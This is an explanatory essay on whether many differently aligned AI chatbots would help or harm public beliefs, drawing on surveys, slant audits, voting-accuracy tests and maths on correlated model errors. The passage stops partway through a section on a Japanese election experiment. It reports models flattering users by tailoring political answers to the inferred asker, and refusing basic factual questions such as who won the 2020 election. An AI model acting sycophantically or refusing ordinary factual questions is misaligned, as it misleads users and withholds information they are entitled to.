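# Would many differently aligned AI models improve what the public believes?

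## What the question asks and how to judge an answer

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions in ordinary language. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People ask these chatbots political questions, such as when the polls open, what tariffs have done to prices, whether a rumour about a candidate is true, and occasionally whom to vote for. The answers depend partly on the developer's choices. Different companies can build models that lean left or right, and those models can rely on different sources and give different figures.

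Differently aligned models are AI models trained or instructed to hold different values, rely on different sources or give different answers to the same question. Scholars disagree about how having many such models would affect public epistemics, meaning how well a society forms accurate beliefs, shares a factual basis for argument and corrects its mistakes. Optimists compare the models to a competitive press, in which newspapers expose each other's errors, while pessimists compare them to a partisan press, in which each political camp has its own outlets and the camps eventually come to accept different facts.

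### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information run from 8% to 40%. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, attributes this range to how the question is asked. The 8% comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). It asked whether they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, which is one purpose at one moment. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

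Broader wording does produce numbers of about that size. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March poll that asked 1,000 adults why they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. In that poll, 56% said they never did, so about 44% used them for at least one purpose. The amount of use that counts matters as much as the topic. In a May Gallup poll, covered in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 7% of adults relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, while 57% did not use it for news at all. The same poll therefore yields 7% or 43%, depending on whether one counts only the heavy users or everyone who uses it at all. The percentage also depends on whether it is a share of all adults or of chatbot users. Pew's 8% of adults is 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for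 election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

The most useful survey question for judging AI's influence on the public is probably how often people use it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 adults, found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day and another 11% at least once a week, so roughly a fifth of adults are regular users. These users don't especially trust chatbots, since only 7% of all adults put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in them for this purpose, the lowest figure for any of the 15 sources in the poll. But questions about chatbots miss people who see AI text without looking for it. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, 65% of Americans see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

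Most political questions that people ask chatbots are factual. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of two collections of chatbot queries. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and requests for facts far outnumbered requests for judgments such as whom to vote for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 248,935 political messages from users by purpose and found that 64.7% sought information or explanation. In Pew's survey, 71% of those who used chatbots for election information were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere, though 40% also wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If chatbots change what the public believes, then, they will do so mainly by answering factual questions and only secondarily by giving political advice.

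### Where a model's values and habits come from

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of web text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers prepared by human contractors. Often, people or another AI model then rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters like answers that mention both sides, or dislike answers that sound harsh, the model learns to mention both sides or avoid sounding harsh, even if nobody writes a political opinion into it.

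Some evidence suggests that the later stages of training affect slant, a steady tilt towards one political side in what a source emphasises or concludes. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) found a leftward slant in the conversational models of the time and a much milder one in base models, though he warns that base models often answer incoherently, which makes their slant harder to measure. He also tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which further training on politically skewed text had moved towards opposite ends of the spectrum. Such training is fairly cheap, so a small organisation could choose its model's slant.

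A chatbot's answers depend on its instructions as well as its training. The company that runs it can put hidden text ahead of the user's question, and that text alone can change the answer. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, saying that execution gives nobody a second chance. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the American states remain divided. Raters found the neutral answers less biased and better.

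Refusing and hedging are habits of the same kind. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, went through his ballot with ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics with him at all. This time it replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Some companies set different limits on what their models will discuss. Speakers at a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025 noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were reluctant to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

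Models can still differ in three ways, which have quite different effects on what the public believes. They can differ in values, as when one model gives more weight to mercy and another to retribution, and no fact about the death penalty settles which is right. They can differ in factual beliefs and in the sources they trust, for instance on whether executions deter murder and which studies to believe. And they can differ in their errors, as when one chatbot invents a candidate and another gets the name right. Differences in error help anyone who checks one model against another. Differences in values don't have to affect what readers learn about the facts, but in practice they do. The Alibaba answer left out deterrence, so a reader who relied on it would not have learned that there was a factual question to ask.

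### Three measures, and an example in which they conflict

Public epistemics is too vague to measure directly, so it helps to split it into three quantities. The first is the accuracy of the average belief, measured by its distance from the truth. The second is factual disagreement, the gap between different groups' beliefs about facts. The third is the speed of correction, measured by how long most people take to give up an error once good evidence against it is available.

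One society's average belief can be more accurate than another's even though each of its members is further from the truth. Suppose the true unemployment rate is 5 per cent. In a society with one model, everybody asks it and believes the rate is 6 per cent. In a society with two models, half the people believe it is 3 per cent and the other half believe it is 7 per cent.

| True figure: 5 | One model | Two models |
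|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | everybody 6 | half 3, half 7 |
| Average belief | 6 | 5 |
| Error of the average | 1 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 4 |
| Error of each person | 1 | 2 |

With two models, the average belief is exactly right, but the two groups are 4 apart and every person is further from the truth than before. An accurate average is useful where a society pools its judgments, as in an election or a market, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. It doesn't help a worker deciding alone whether this is a good month to resign. The average is also exactly right only if the two models have equal audiences. If 80% of people use the model that answers 7, the average belief is 6.2, which is further from the truth than with one model.

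The example does not show how quickly errors would be corrected. With a single model, the developer could correct everyone's belief with one update, but nobody has seen a different figure that would prompt a check. With two models, anyone who sees both 3 and 7 knows that at least one is wrong, but both developers must then fix their models, and both sets of users must accept the correction.

There is no formula for weighing these quantities against each other. People who mostly fear bad policy will care about the average, while those who fear that citizens can no longer argue with each other will care about the gap. The American public takes the gap seriously. In the AP-NORC poll, 43% blamed political division mainly on people relying on different facts, while 54% blamed different beliefs about how to solve the country's problems.

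People use "polarization" to mean several things, including disagreement about facts, disagreement about policy, and dislike of the other side. Two voters can agree that unemployment is 5% and still want opposite policies on benefits. They can also dislike each other for belonging to the other side, whatever they think about benefits, and political scientists call this affective polarization. An experiment that finds an effect on one of these does not show an effect on the others.

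*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, draws a distinction that bears on how quickly false beliefs are corrected. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear other views, perhaps by accident, and hearing them can be enough to burst the bubble. People in an echo chamber do hear other views but have learned to distrust those who hold them. More exposure may then make matters worse, because each hostile voice reinforces that distrust. A user who never opens a second chatbot is in a bubble, while one who has learned to see every rival chatbot as propaganda is in an echo chamber, and a better answer from a rival will not help the second user much.

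### Four arrangements to compare

"Many models" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different ones. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart.

- One dominant model answers nearly everybody. Its errors become everybody's errors.
- Several similar models compete. The companies differ, but the models learned from much the same text by much the same methods, so they have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions. In the example, three chatbots might all answer 6, and a careful user who consulted all three would come away more confident and no better informed.
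- Several different models compete, with different slants or different errors. This is the case with 3 and 7.
- One model personalizes, giving different answers to different users because of what it knows or infers about them. It could tell half the country 3 and the other half 7 under a single brand name, and users would find out only by comparing notes.

Chatbots already personalize their political answers to some extent. Just before the midterm elections of November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same political questions from their own accounts, first with its memory of past conversations on and then with it off. In a preliminary analysis, answers given with memory on were closer to the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open endorsement, so the tilt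 lay in the answers' emphasis. Models can also be sycophantic, which means they tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Johnson, the West Virginia voter, told NPR that he thought of ChatGPT as a people pleaser.

### The argument for variety and the argument against it

The argument that variety improves public epistemics has three premises.

1. Different models make different errors, so a mistake in one is often absent from another.
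2. Somebody compares the answers: users themselves, or journalists, researchers and rival companies on their behalf.
3. Competition punishes falsehood. Users leave a model that rivals have caught out, and developers therefore take care.

If all three hold, errors partly cancel in the average belief and do not last long.

The classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an opinion silenced by authority may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks, and that even a true opinion becomes dogma when nobody contests it. He was less optimistic about partisans than people who cite him tend to be. He conceded that free discussion often makes sects more sectarian, and held that the clash of opinions benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". Mill's case therefore rests heavily on the second premise, because it requires bystanders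 who hear both sides.

Recent advocates of variety in AI have often been concerned with power and consent rather than accuracy. Several participants in the Hoover Institution meeting convened by Hall, a political economist at Stanford, expected a marketplace where users would choose among models with different political values. They granted that this risked echo chambers but still preferred it to a few companies imposing their beliefs on everyone. Hall later told Harrison that a choice of models lowers the stakes and leaves people feeling less coerced. This argument could succeed even if variety did nothing for accuracy.

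The argument that variety damages public epistemics has four premises.

1. People sort: those with different politics end up with different models, because each user prefers a congenial source, one whose slant matches the user's own views.
2. Audiences push models apart, as developers adapt their products to the users they have or hope to win.
3. Congenial sources move beliefs. They do more than repeat to people what they already think.
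4. As a result, groups lose the common facts that they need in order to argue and to correct each other.

In January 2025, Rozado expected that better open models and cheaper fine-tuning would make it easier to build models for particular ideological, moral or religious outlooks, and he warned that users might gravitate to the ones that reinforced their beliefs. He also argued that if all models lean the same way, a society may lose the range of views it needs for hard problems, or may split into people who treat AI as an authority and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. That split would resemble one of Nguyen's echo chambers, and it could arise without any variety among models. Hall asked whether it is good or bad if the AI you choose for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

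The two conclusions are compatible because variety can improve the average and widen the gap at once, as the case of 3 and 7 shows. The arguments conflict over which models' answers people see. If people sort themselves completely among the models and never switch, ordinary users do not compare answers, and correction depends on whether journalists and researchers compare them and whether users believe the result. If even a modest number of people consult more than one model, Mill's bystanders exist. Both arguments also assume that the available models really differ, which having several companies in the market does not guarantee.

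## How much today's models differ

Some of today's models give nearly opposite answers to the same political question. On October 21, 2026, a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. When GPT picked a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. But differences are much smaller in tests that don't involve choosing a candidate, and models with different political values can still agree on facts and use the same sources.

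### Candidates and policies

林 (2026) describes the test in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Convovo's published data and code. Convovo sent its questions through the companies' APIs, which developers use to build models into their own products, and let both models search the web. In each prompt, Convovo named a race for Congress or governor, but no candidates or parties, and asked whom the user should vote for. It told the model to give one name and not to hedge, dodge or list both sides without deciding. Convovo asked about each race three times, so each model gave 1,437 answers.

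| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

The 97% and 92% figures exclude the last two rows. Across all answers, GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time. Each model refused more than a fifth of the time, despite instructions not to.

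A forced choice shows which way a model leans and how consistently, but little about how strongly. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would score 100%, and so would one that strongly preferred the Democrat every time. Ordinary users don't get these answers. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused, which is consistent with the Algorithms+Elections Project's finding that ChatGPT rarely endorsed a candidate openly. The picks matter mainly to people who use a model through another company's product, where the rules of the developer's own app may not apply.

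Text that Convovo could not see may also have influenced Grok's picks. Convovo added no hidden instructions, but every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the team could neither read nor remove. Web search may have influenced the picks too. In a follow-up, Convovo switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the follow-up changed two things at once, it can't show whether Grok's Republican picks had come from what it found online. The party labels alone could have caused the refusals.

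Grok's Republican picks are surprising because earlier evidence suggested that nearly all models lean left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans make about 180,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The raters, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all of the 24 models as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. These are perceptions, so they don't show how accurate the answers were. If most Americans were wrong about some topic in a conservative direction, an accurate answer would look left-leaning to them.

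The two tests differ in ways that could explain the contrast. The ratings date from 2025, so they cover older models, and people were judging written answers rather than a bare name. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, September 2026) helps because it tested recent models, including Grok 4.3, on ordinary writing tasks. The researchers took 107 proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax or a third legal gender, from the quizzes that Swedish newspapers and news agencies offer to voters. They combined each proposal with 77 kinds of writing request, and worded every request neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. Six models produced 148,302 texts.

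Claude, Gemini, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral took similar positions on the proposals. ChatGPT more often gave neutral or ambivalent answers. Grok differed from the others mostly on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin.

On this evidence, Grok agrees with its rivals on many questions and differs from them on a few that sharply divide American parties. A model with distinctive positions on migration, crime and gender could well choose the Republican in almost every race when it has to pick a candidate, even if it wrote much the same essay on aviation taxes as Claude.

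### How much depends on who is asking

Most of these results come from audits, in which researchers send a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that audits partly measure sycophancy, because a model infers that the asker is probably an academic and predicts that an academic would prefer liberal answers.

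The researchers gave three standard questionnaires to six models, not including Grok, in April 2026. The largest had 1,540 questions from Pew surveys that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. For each question, the researchers calculated whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how large a share of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other set. If most Democrats strongly agree with a statement and most Republicans strongly disagree, a model that merely agrees is closer to the Democrats.

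When the prompt said nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel then put one sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." That share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. By the distance measure, the models moved about eight times as far right for the Republican as they moved left for the Democrat.

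A simple explanation for this lopsidedness is that the models were already answering as if the asker were progressive. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the asker, 87% when the asker identified as progressive, and 19% when the asker identified as conservative. In a separate test, the models were asked to describe the likely asker, and they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 replies. In many replies, they gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

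Sycophancy probably isn't the whole explanation. A model might take "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of this almost certainly happens. The 75% could also arise because a model that leans left for other reasons attributes its own answer to the asker.

The evidence for a left lean holds up despite this objection. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the asker claim to be an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey. None of these moved the answers by even a tenth as much as the conservative asker did. The objection applies less to the ratings by 10,007 Americans, because they rated written answers to everyday prompts, without the multiple-choice format that signals a researcher is asking. The contrast between GPT and Grok is also hard to explain by sycophancy towards an auditor,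 because both received the same prompt and would have had to infer opposite things about who was asking.

The objection does undermine using a single score to describe how a model treats everyone. When the asker stated no identity, the six models were within seven percentage points of each other on the partisan Pew questions. Adding one sentence about the asker moved each model by at least 28 points. The answers a conservative gets would therefore depend more on whether they mention being conservative than on which of these six models they use.

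However, few people state their party before each question, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this and found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers only slightly towards the user's party. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT, which had only past conversations to go on. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side. The judges are a weak point, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models are poor at predicting which answers people will see as biased. Still, the shift they measured was much smaller than the reversal that one explicit sentence produced.

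### American and Chinese models

The country where a developer works also affects how its model describes political figures. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues, who measured models' opinions indirectly. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, then gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked how positively it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale.

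Western models wrote more favourably about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models wrote more favourably about those associated with state stability and economic control, and more critically about people China regards as dissidents. Models from the same country also differed. Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. The same model could also lean differently in Chinese than in English.

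De Bie thinks the individual effects may be small but could add up when so many people use the models. The study included GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the size of the gaps may have changed since. The Swedish results suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the subject, since DeepSeek was close to Claude and Gemini on Swedish taxes, welfare and crime. Chinese authorities have far more reason to care what a chatbot writes about a Chinese dissident than about a Swedish aviation tax.

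Whether a portrait of a dissident is favourable depends mostly on emphasis, and a favourable and an unfavourable one can both be accurate. Censorship removes facts altogether, as with DeepSeek's reluctance to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, though the model may still have learned those facts. Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* quotes an article in *The Economist* about the researchers Can Rager and David Bau, who were able to examine DeepSeek's reasoning because anyone can download, inspect and modify the model. *The Economist* concludes that Chinese models "know the truth, but also know not to say it".

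Someone who relies on one model is left unaware of the event rather than misinformed about it. A second model can easily fix that if the user has access to one and knows there is something to ask. This is probably the clearest case of models from different countries helping people learn facts.

### Accuracy on questions with a right answer

American voters can get better or worse information about voting depending on which chatbot they ask. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, tested six models on questions about voting for its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four scored much lower: Grok 4.3 at 66%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 63% and Meta's Muse Spark at 61%.

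Across all six models, 12% of the answers could have misled people in ways that affected their ability to vote. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late, and DeepSeek relied on outdated information more than the others.

These gaps don't follow political lines. Grok and Claude scored within two points of each other, although Grok differed from Claude on several political issues in Sweden. Voters can also check these mistakes quickly against official sources. A voter who gets November 4 from one chatbot and November 3 from another has no political reason to prefer either answer and good reason to look up the date.

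Products from the same company can also differ. In late October 2026, Google's AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine, declined to tell some Americans who had won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, collected reports from journalists who tried it. Google's Gemini app answered that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. AI Mode answered correctly for people in other countries and for people using software that made them appear to be abroad. One journalist in Britain got the correct answer until she made her connection appear to come from the United States.

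Novak (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote*, reports that users instead saw a suggestion to consult the certified reports of the Federal Election Commission. Google told him that it was fixing the problem. Molloy objects that nobody outside Google can check the company's explanation that this was a technical gap. AI Mode didn't name the wrong winner, but people who wrongly believe that Donald Trump won in 2020 could easily read a refusal as a sign that the result is in doubt.

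### What the models read

Two models can agree on the facts of a race but get them from different sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

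The models searched for different things and cited different sources. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mainly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news, with others to Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

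This may help explain ISD's results. A model that uses state election offices as sources should do well on deadlines and identification rules, and GPT came first there while Claude came fourth. The link is only a plausible guess, because the two studies used different questions and possibly different versions of the models.

The models also differed in the news outlet they used most. GPT used the Associated Press, Claude used Yahoo and Gemini used PBS. Grok, which mostly recommended Republicans, used the liberal-leaning *New York Times*. The two tests used different questions, but together they suggest that a model's sources are a poor guide to its slant. A model can take facts from a newspaper favoured by one side and weigh them by the other side's values, as people do.

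Low overlap in sources also makes the models look more independent than they are. Yahoo republishes stories from many other outlets, so Claude and GPT could cite different pages and still depend on the same reporter. Models also sometimes cite the same source. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests by *The Washington Post* involving the Ballot Brief, a website meant to influence what chatbots say about elections. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and uses AI to produce it. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. A user who checked one of these chatbots against another could therefore have received two answers based on Torres Ezrick's site.

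### Where models diverge and where they agree

Models differ most when a prompt forces them to choose between parties, and on a few subjects where people disagree about values. Grok differs most from its rivals on migration, crime and gender. Chinese models differ most from American ones on state authority, dissent and China itself, where they may also leave out facts. Models also read different web pages, though this isn't obviously connected to their politics.

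On most other policy questions the models are fairly similar, and those other than Grok lean mildly left when the asker gives no hint of a preference. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both decline to tell people how to vote. On factual questions about American elections, the differences in these tests came from refusals, omissions and ordinary mistakes. The tests did not find models contradicting each other about whether Biden or Trump won in 2020.

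## When the errors of different models cancel out

The argument for variety begins with the premise that different models make different errors, in which case a majority vote or an average of several models can be much more accurate than a typical model. The gain depends on how often the models are wrong together, and recent measurements show that this happens far more often than it would by chance.

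### Majorities

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result now called the jury theorem. It applies when a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

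Suppose five independent models each answer correctly 70% of the time. All five are right on 17% of questions, exactly four on 36% and exactly three on 31%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine such models, it would be right 90% of the time. By the same theorem, the majority is less accurate than a single model when each model is wrong more than half the time. If each of five models were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time.

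Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two conditions, competence and independence, are in tension. One reason is that voters usually become competent by studying good evidence, and if they all study the same evidence and it is misleading, they will all be wrong. Language models are an extreme case, because much of their competence comes from training on largely the same web text. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions.

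### Averages

When the answer is a number, people can average the models' estimates instead of counting votes. An exact identity links the accuracy of the average to the accuracy of its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

The spread here is the variance of the estimates around their average. The identity holds for any set of numbers, because the average of the squared errors always equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors.

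In the earlier unemployment example, where the true figure was 5 and the models answered 3 and 7, the average squared error and the spread were both 4, so they cancelled and the average answer was correct. If the models had answered 6 and 8, the average squared error would have been 5 and the spread only 1. The average answer, 7, would have been off by 2 because both estimates would have been too high.

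By this identity, adding a model that disagrees with the others makes the average estimate more accurate only if it adds more to the spread than to the average squared error. Suppose a third model answers 11, joining the pair that answered 3 and 7. The spread rises from 4 to 10.7, but the average squared error rises from 4 to 14.7, and the average estimate moves from 5, the correct answer, to 7.

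A second formula shows how much averaging should help before anyone knows the answers. Suppose each model is right on average but typically misses by an amount s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the models always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The variance of the average of n estimates is then:

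s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding models shrinks the part with n in it but not the part with r alone. For five models with s = 10, if r = 0, the variance is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and its square root, the typical error, is about 4.5. If r = 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.08) = 68, and the typical error is about 8.2.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
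| 20 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, someone who has consulted five models can gain only another half a point by consulting every other model.

### Slant, values and errors

The variance formula assumes that each model is right on average. If all the models miss in the same direction by an average of b, the expected squared error of their average grows by b², however many models there are. Suppose b is 6 and the other errors are independent. The average of five models then has a typical error of about 7.5, and the average of an unlimited number still has an error of 6. If the mild left lean that most models share comes with factual errors, averaging those models won't remove the errors.

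A model with the opposite slant can help only when the truth lies between the two models' answers. If a left-leaning model answers 7 and a right-leaning one answers 6 when the true figure is 5, their average of 6.5 is worse than the right-leaning model's answer. A politically balanced set of models can therefore still be wrong on average.

Giving models different values doesn't ensure that they make different errors. If a company fine-tuned one base model into a left-wing version and a right-wing version, the two might argue opposite sides of the death penalty but give the same wrong murder rate, because the base model learned it in pretraining. Models with similar values can also make different errors. Claude and Gemini took similar positions on Swedish policy proposals, yet Gemini did much better on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's questions about how to vote. Cancelling errors depends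 on models having different evidence or reasoning about it differently, and a model's politics is a poor guide to either.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

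Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would tend to pick the same ones. This could partly explain the study's most important result, that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Accurate models mostly miss the trickiest questions, where one wrong answer may look especially plausible. Whatever the cause, users who consult a second good model will often see it repeat the first one's mistake. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

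Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For n models with average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which is the variance formula rearranged. The nine models came to 2.2 votes, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

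The majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had been just as accurate individually but had made independent errors. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli's figures may overstate the problem for plain questions of fact. A third of the items came from those the human annotators disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" are unusual readings of an ambiguous sentence. But when Kohli had the nine models choose the better of two answers instead, they were again worth only about two votes.

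Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote or choice among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs had put the share of problems that every model would fail at only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures may be grading errors, since the strongest of these models rarely fail at school-competition maths.

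Chen's results also contain the best evidence that some models are right where others are wrong. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 97% of the questions. The difficulty was recognising the correct answer. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four automatic methods of picking which model to trust for each question. The most successful captured 9% of the possible gain, which was too little to distinguish from zero. A person who gets the answer 3 from one chatbot and 7 from another also has to work out which to trust.

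Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that choosing models from different companies barely helps their errors cancel out. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its text. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

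Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence or because they share a tendency to accept it. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same one at a rate of p² + r·p(1 − p). When p is 20%, independent models would both accept 4% of false claims, models with a correlation of 0.36 would accept 9.8%, and models with a correlation of 0.26 would accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but a model that wrongly accepts only 10% replaces one of the two, the general form of the formula gives a rate of 6.3%. For a second opinion, a more accurate model is therefore a better choice than an equally fallible one from a different company.

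*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) is more encouraging about variety. It collected 70 million claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, and found that the claims had become substantially more diverse over three years, though larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. So people can get a wider range of information from models than before. This doesn't show that the models' errors have become less correlated, because two models can make entirely different claims about a topic that are all true.

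These studies mostly used exam questions, maths and logic. None compared left-leaning and right-leaning models on disputed political facts, so the error correlation that matters most for what the public believes is still unknown. It could be lower than 0.39 if slanted models consult different sources, or higher if few sources cover the subject.

### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

Models from rival companies can converge on the same political answer, as an experiment during Japan's February 2026 general election shows. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each profile gave the voter's sex and region and whether they lived in a city. Most also stated a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of 12 issues. The researchers told the models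 to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

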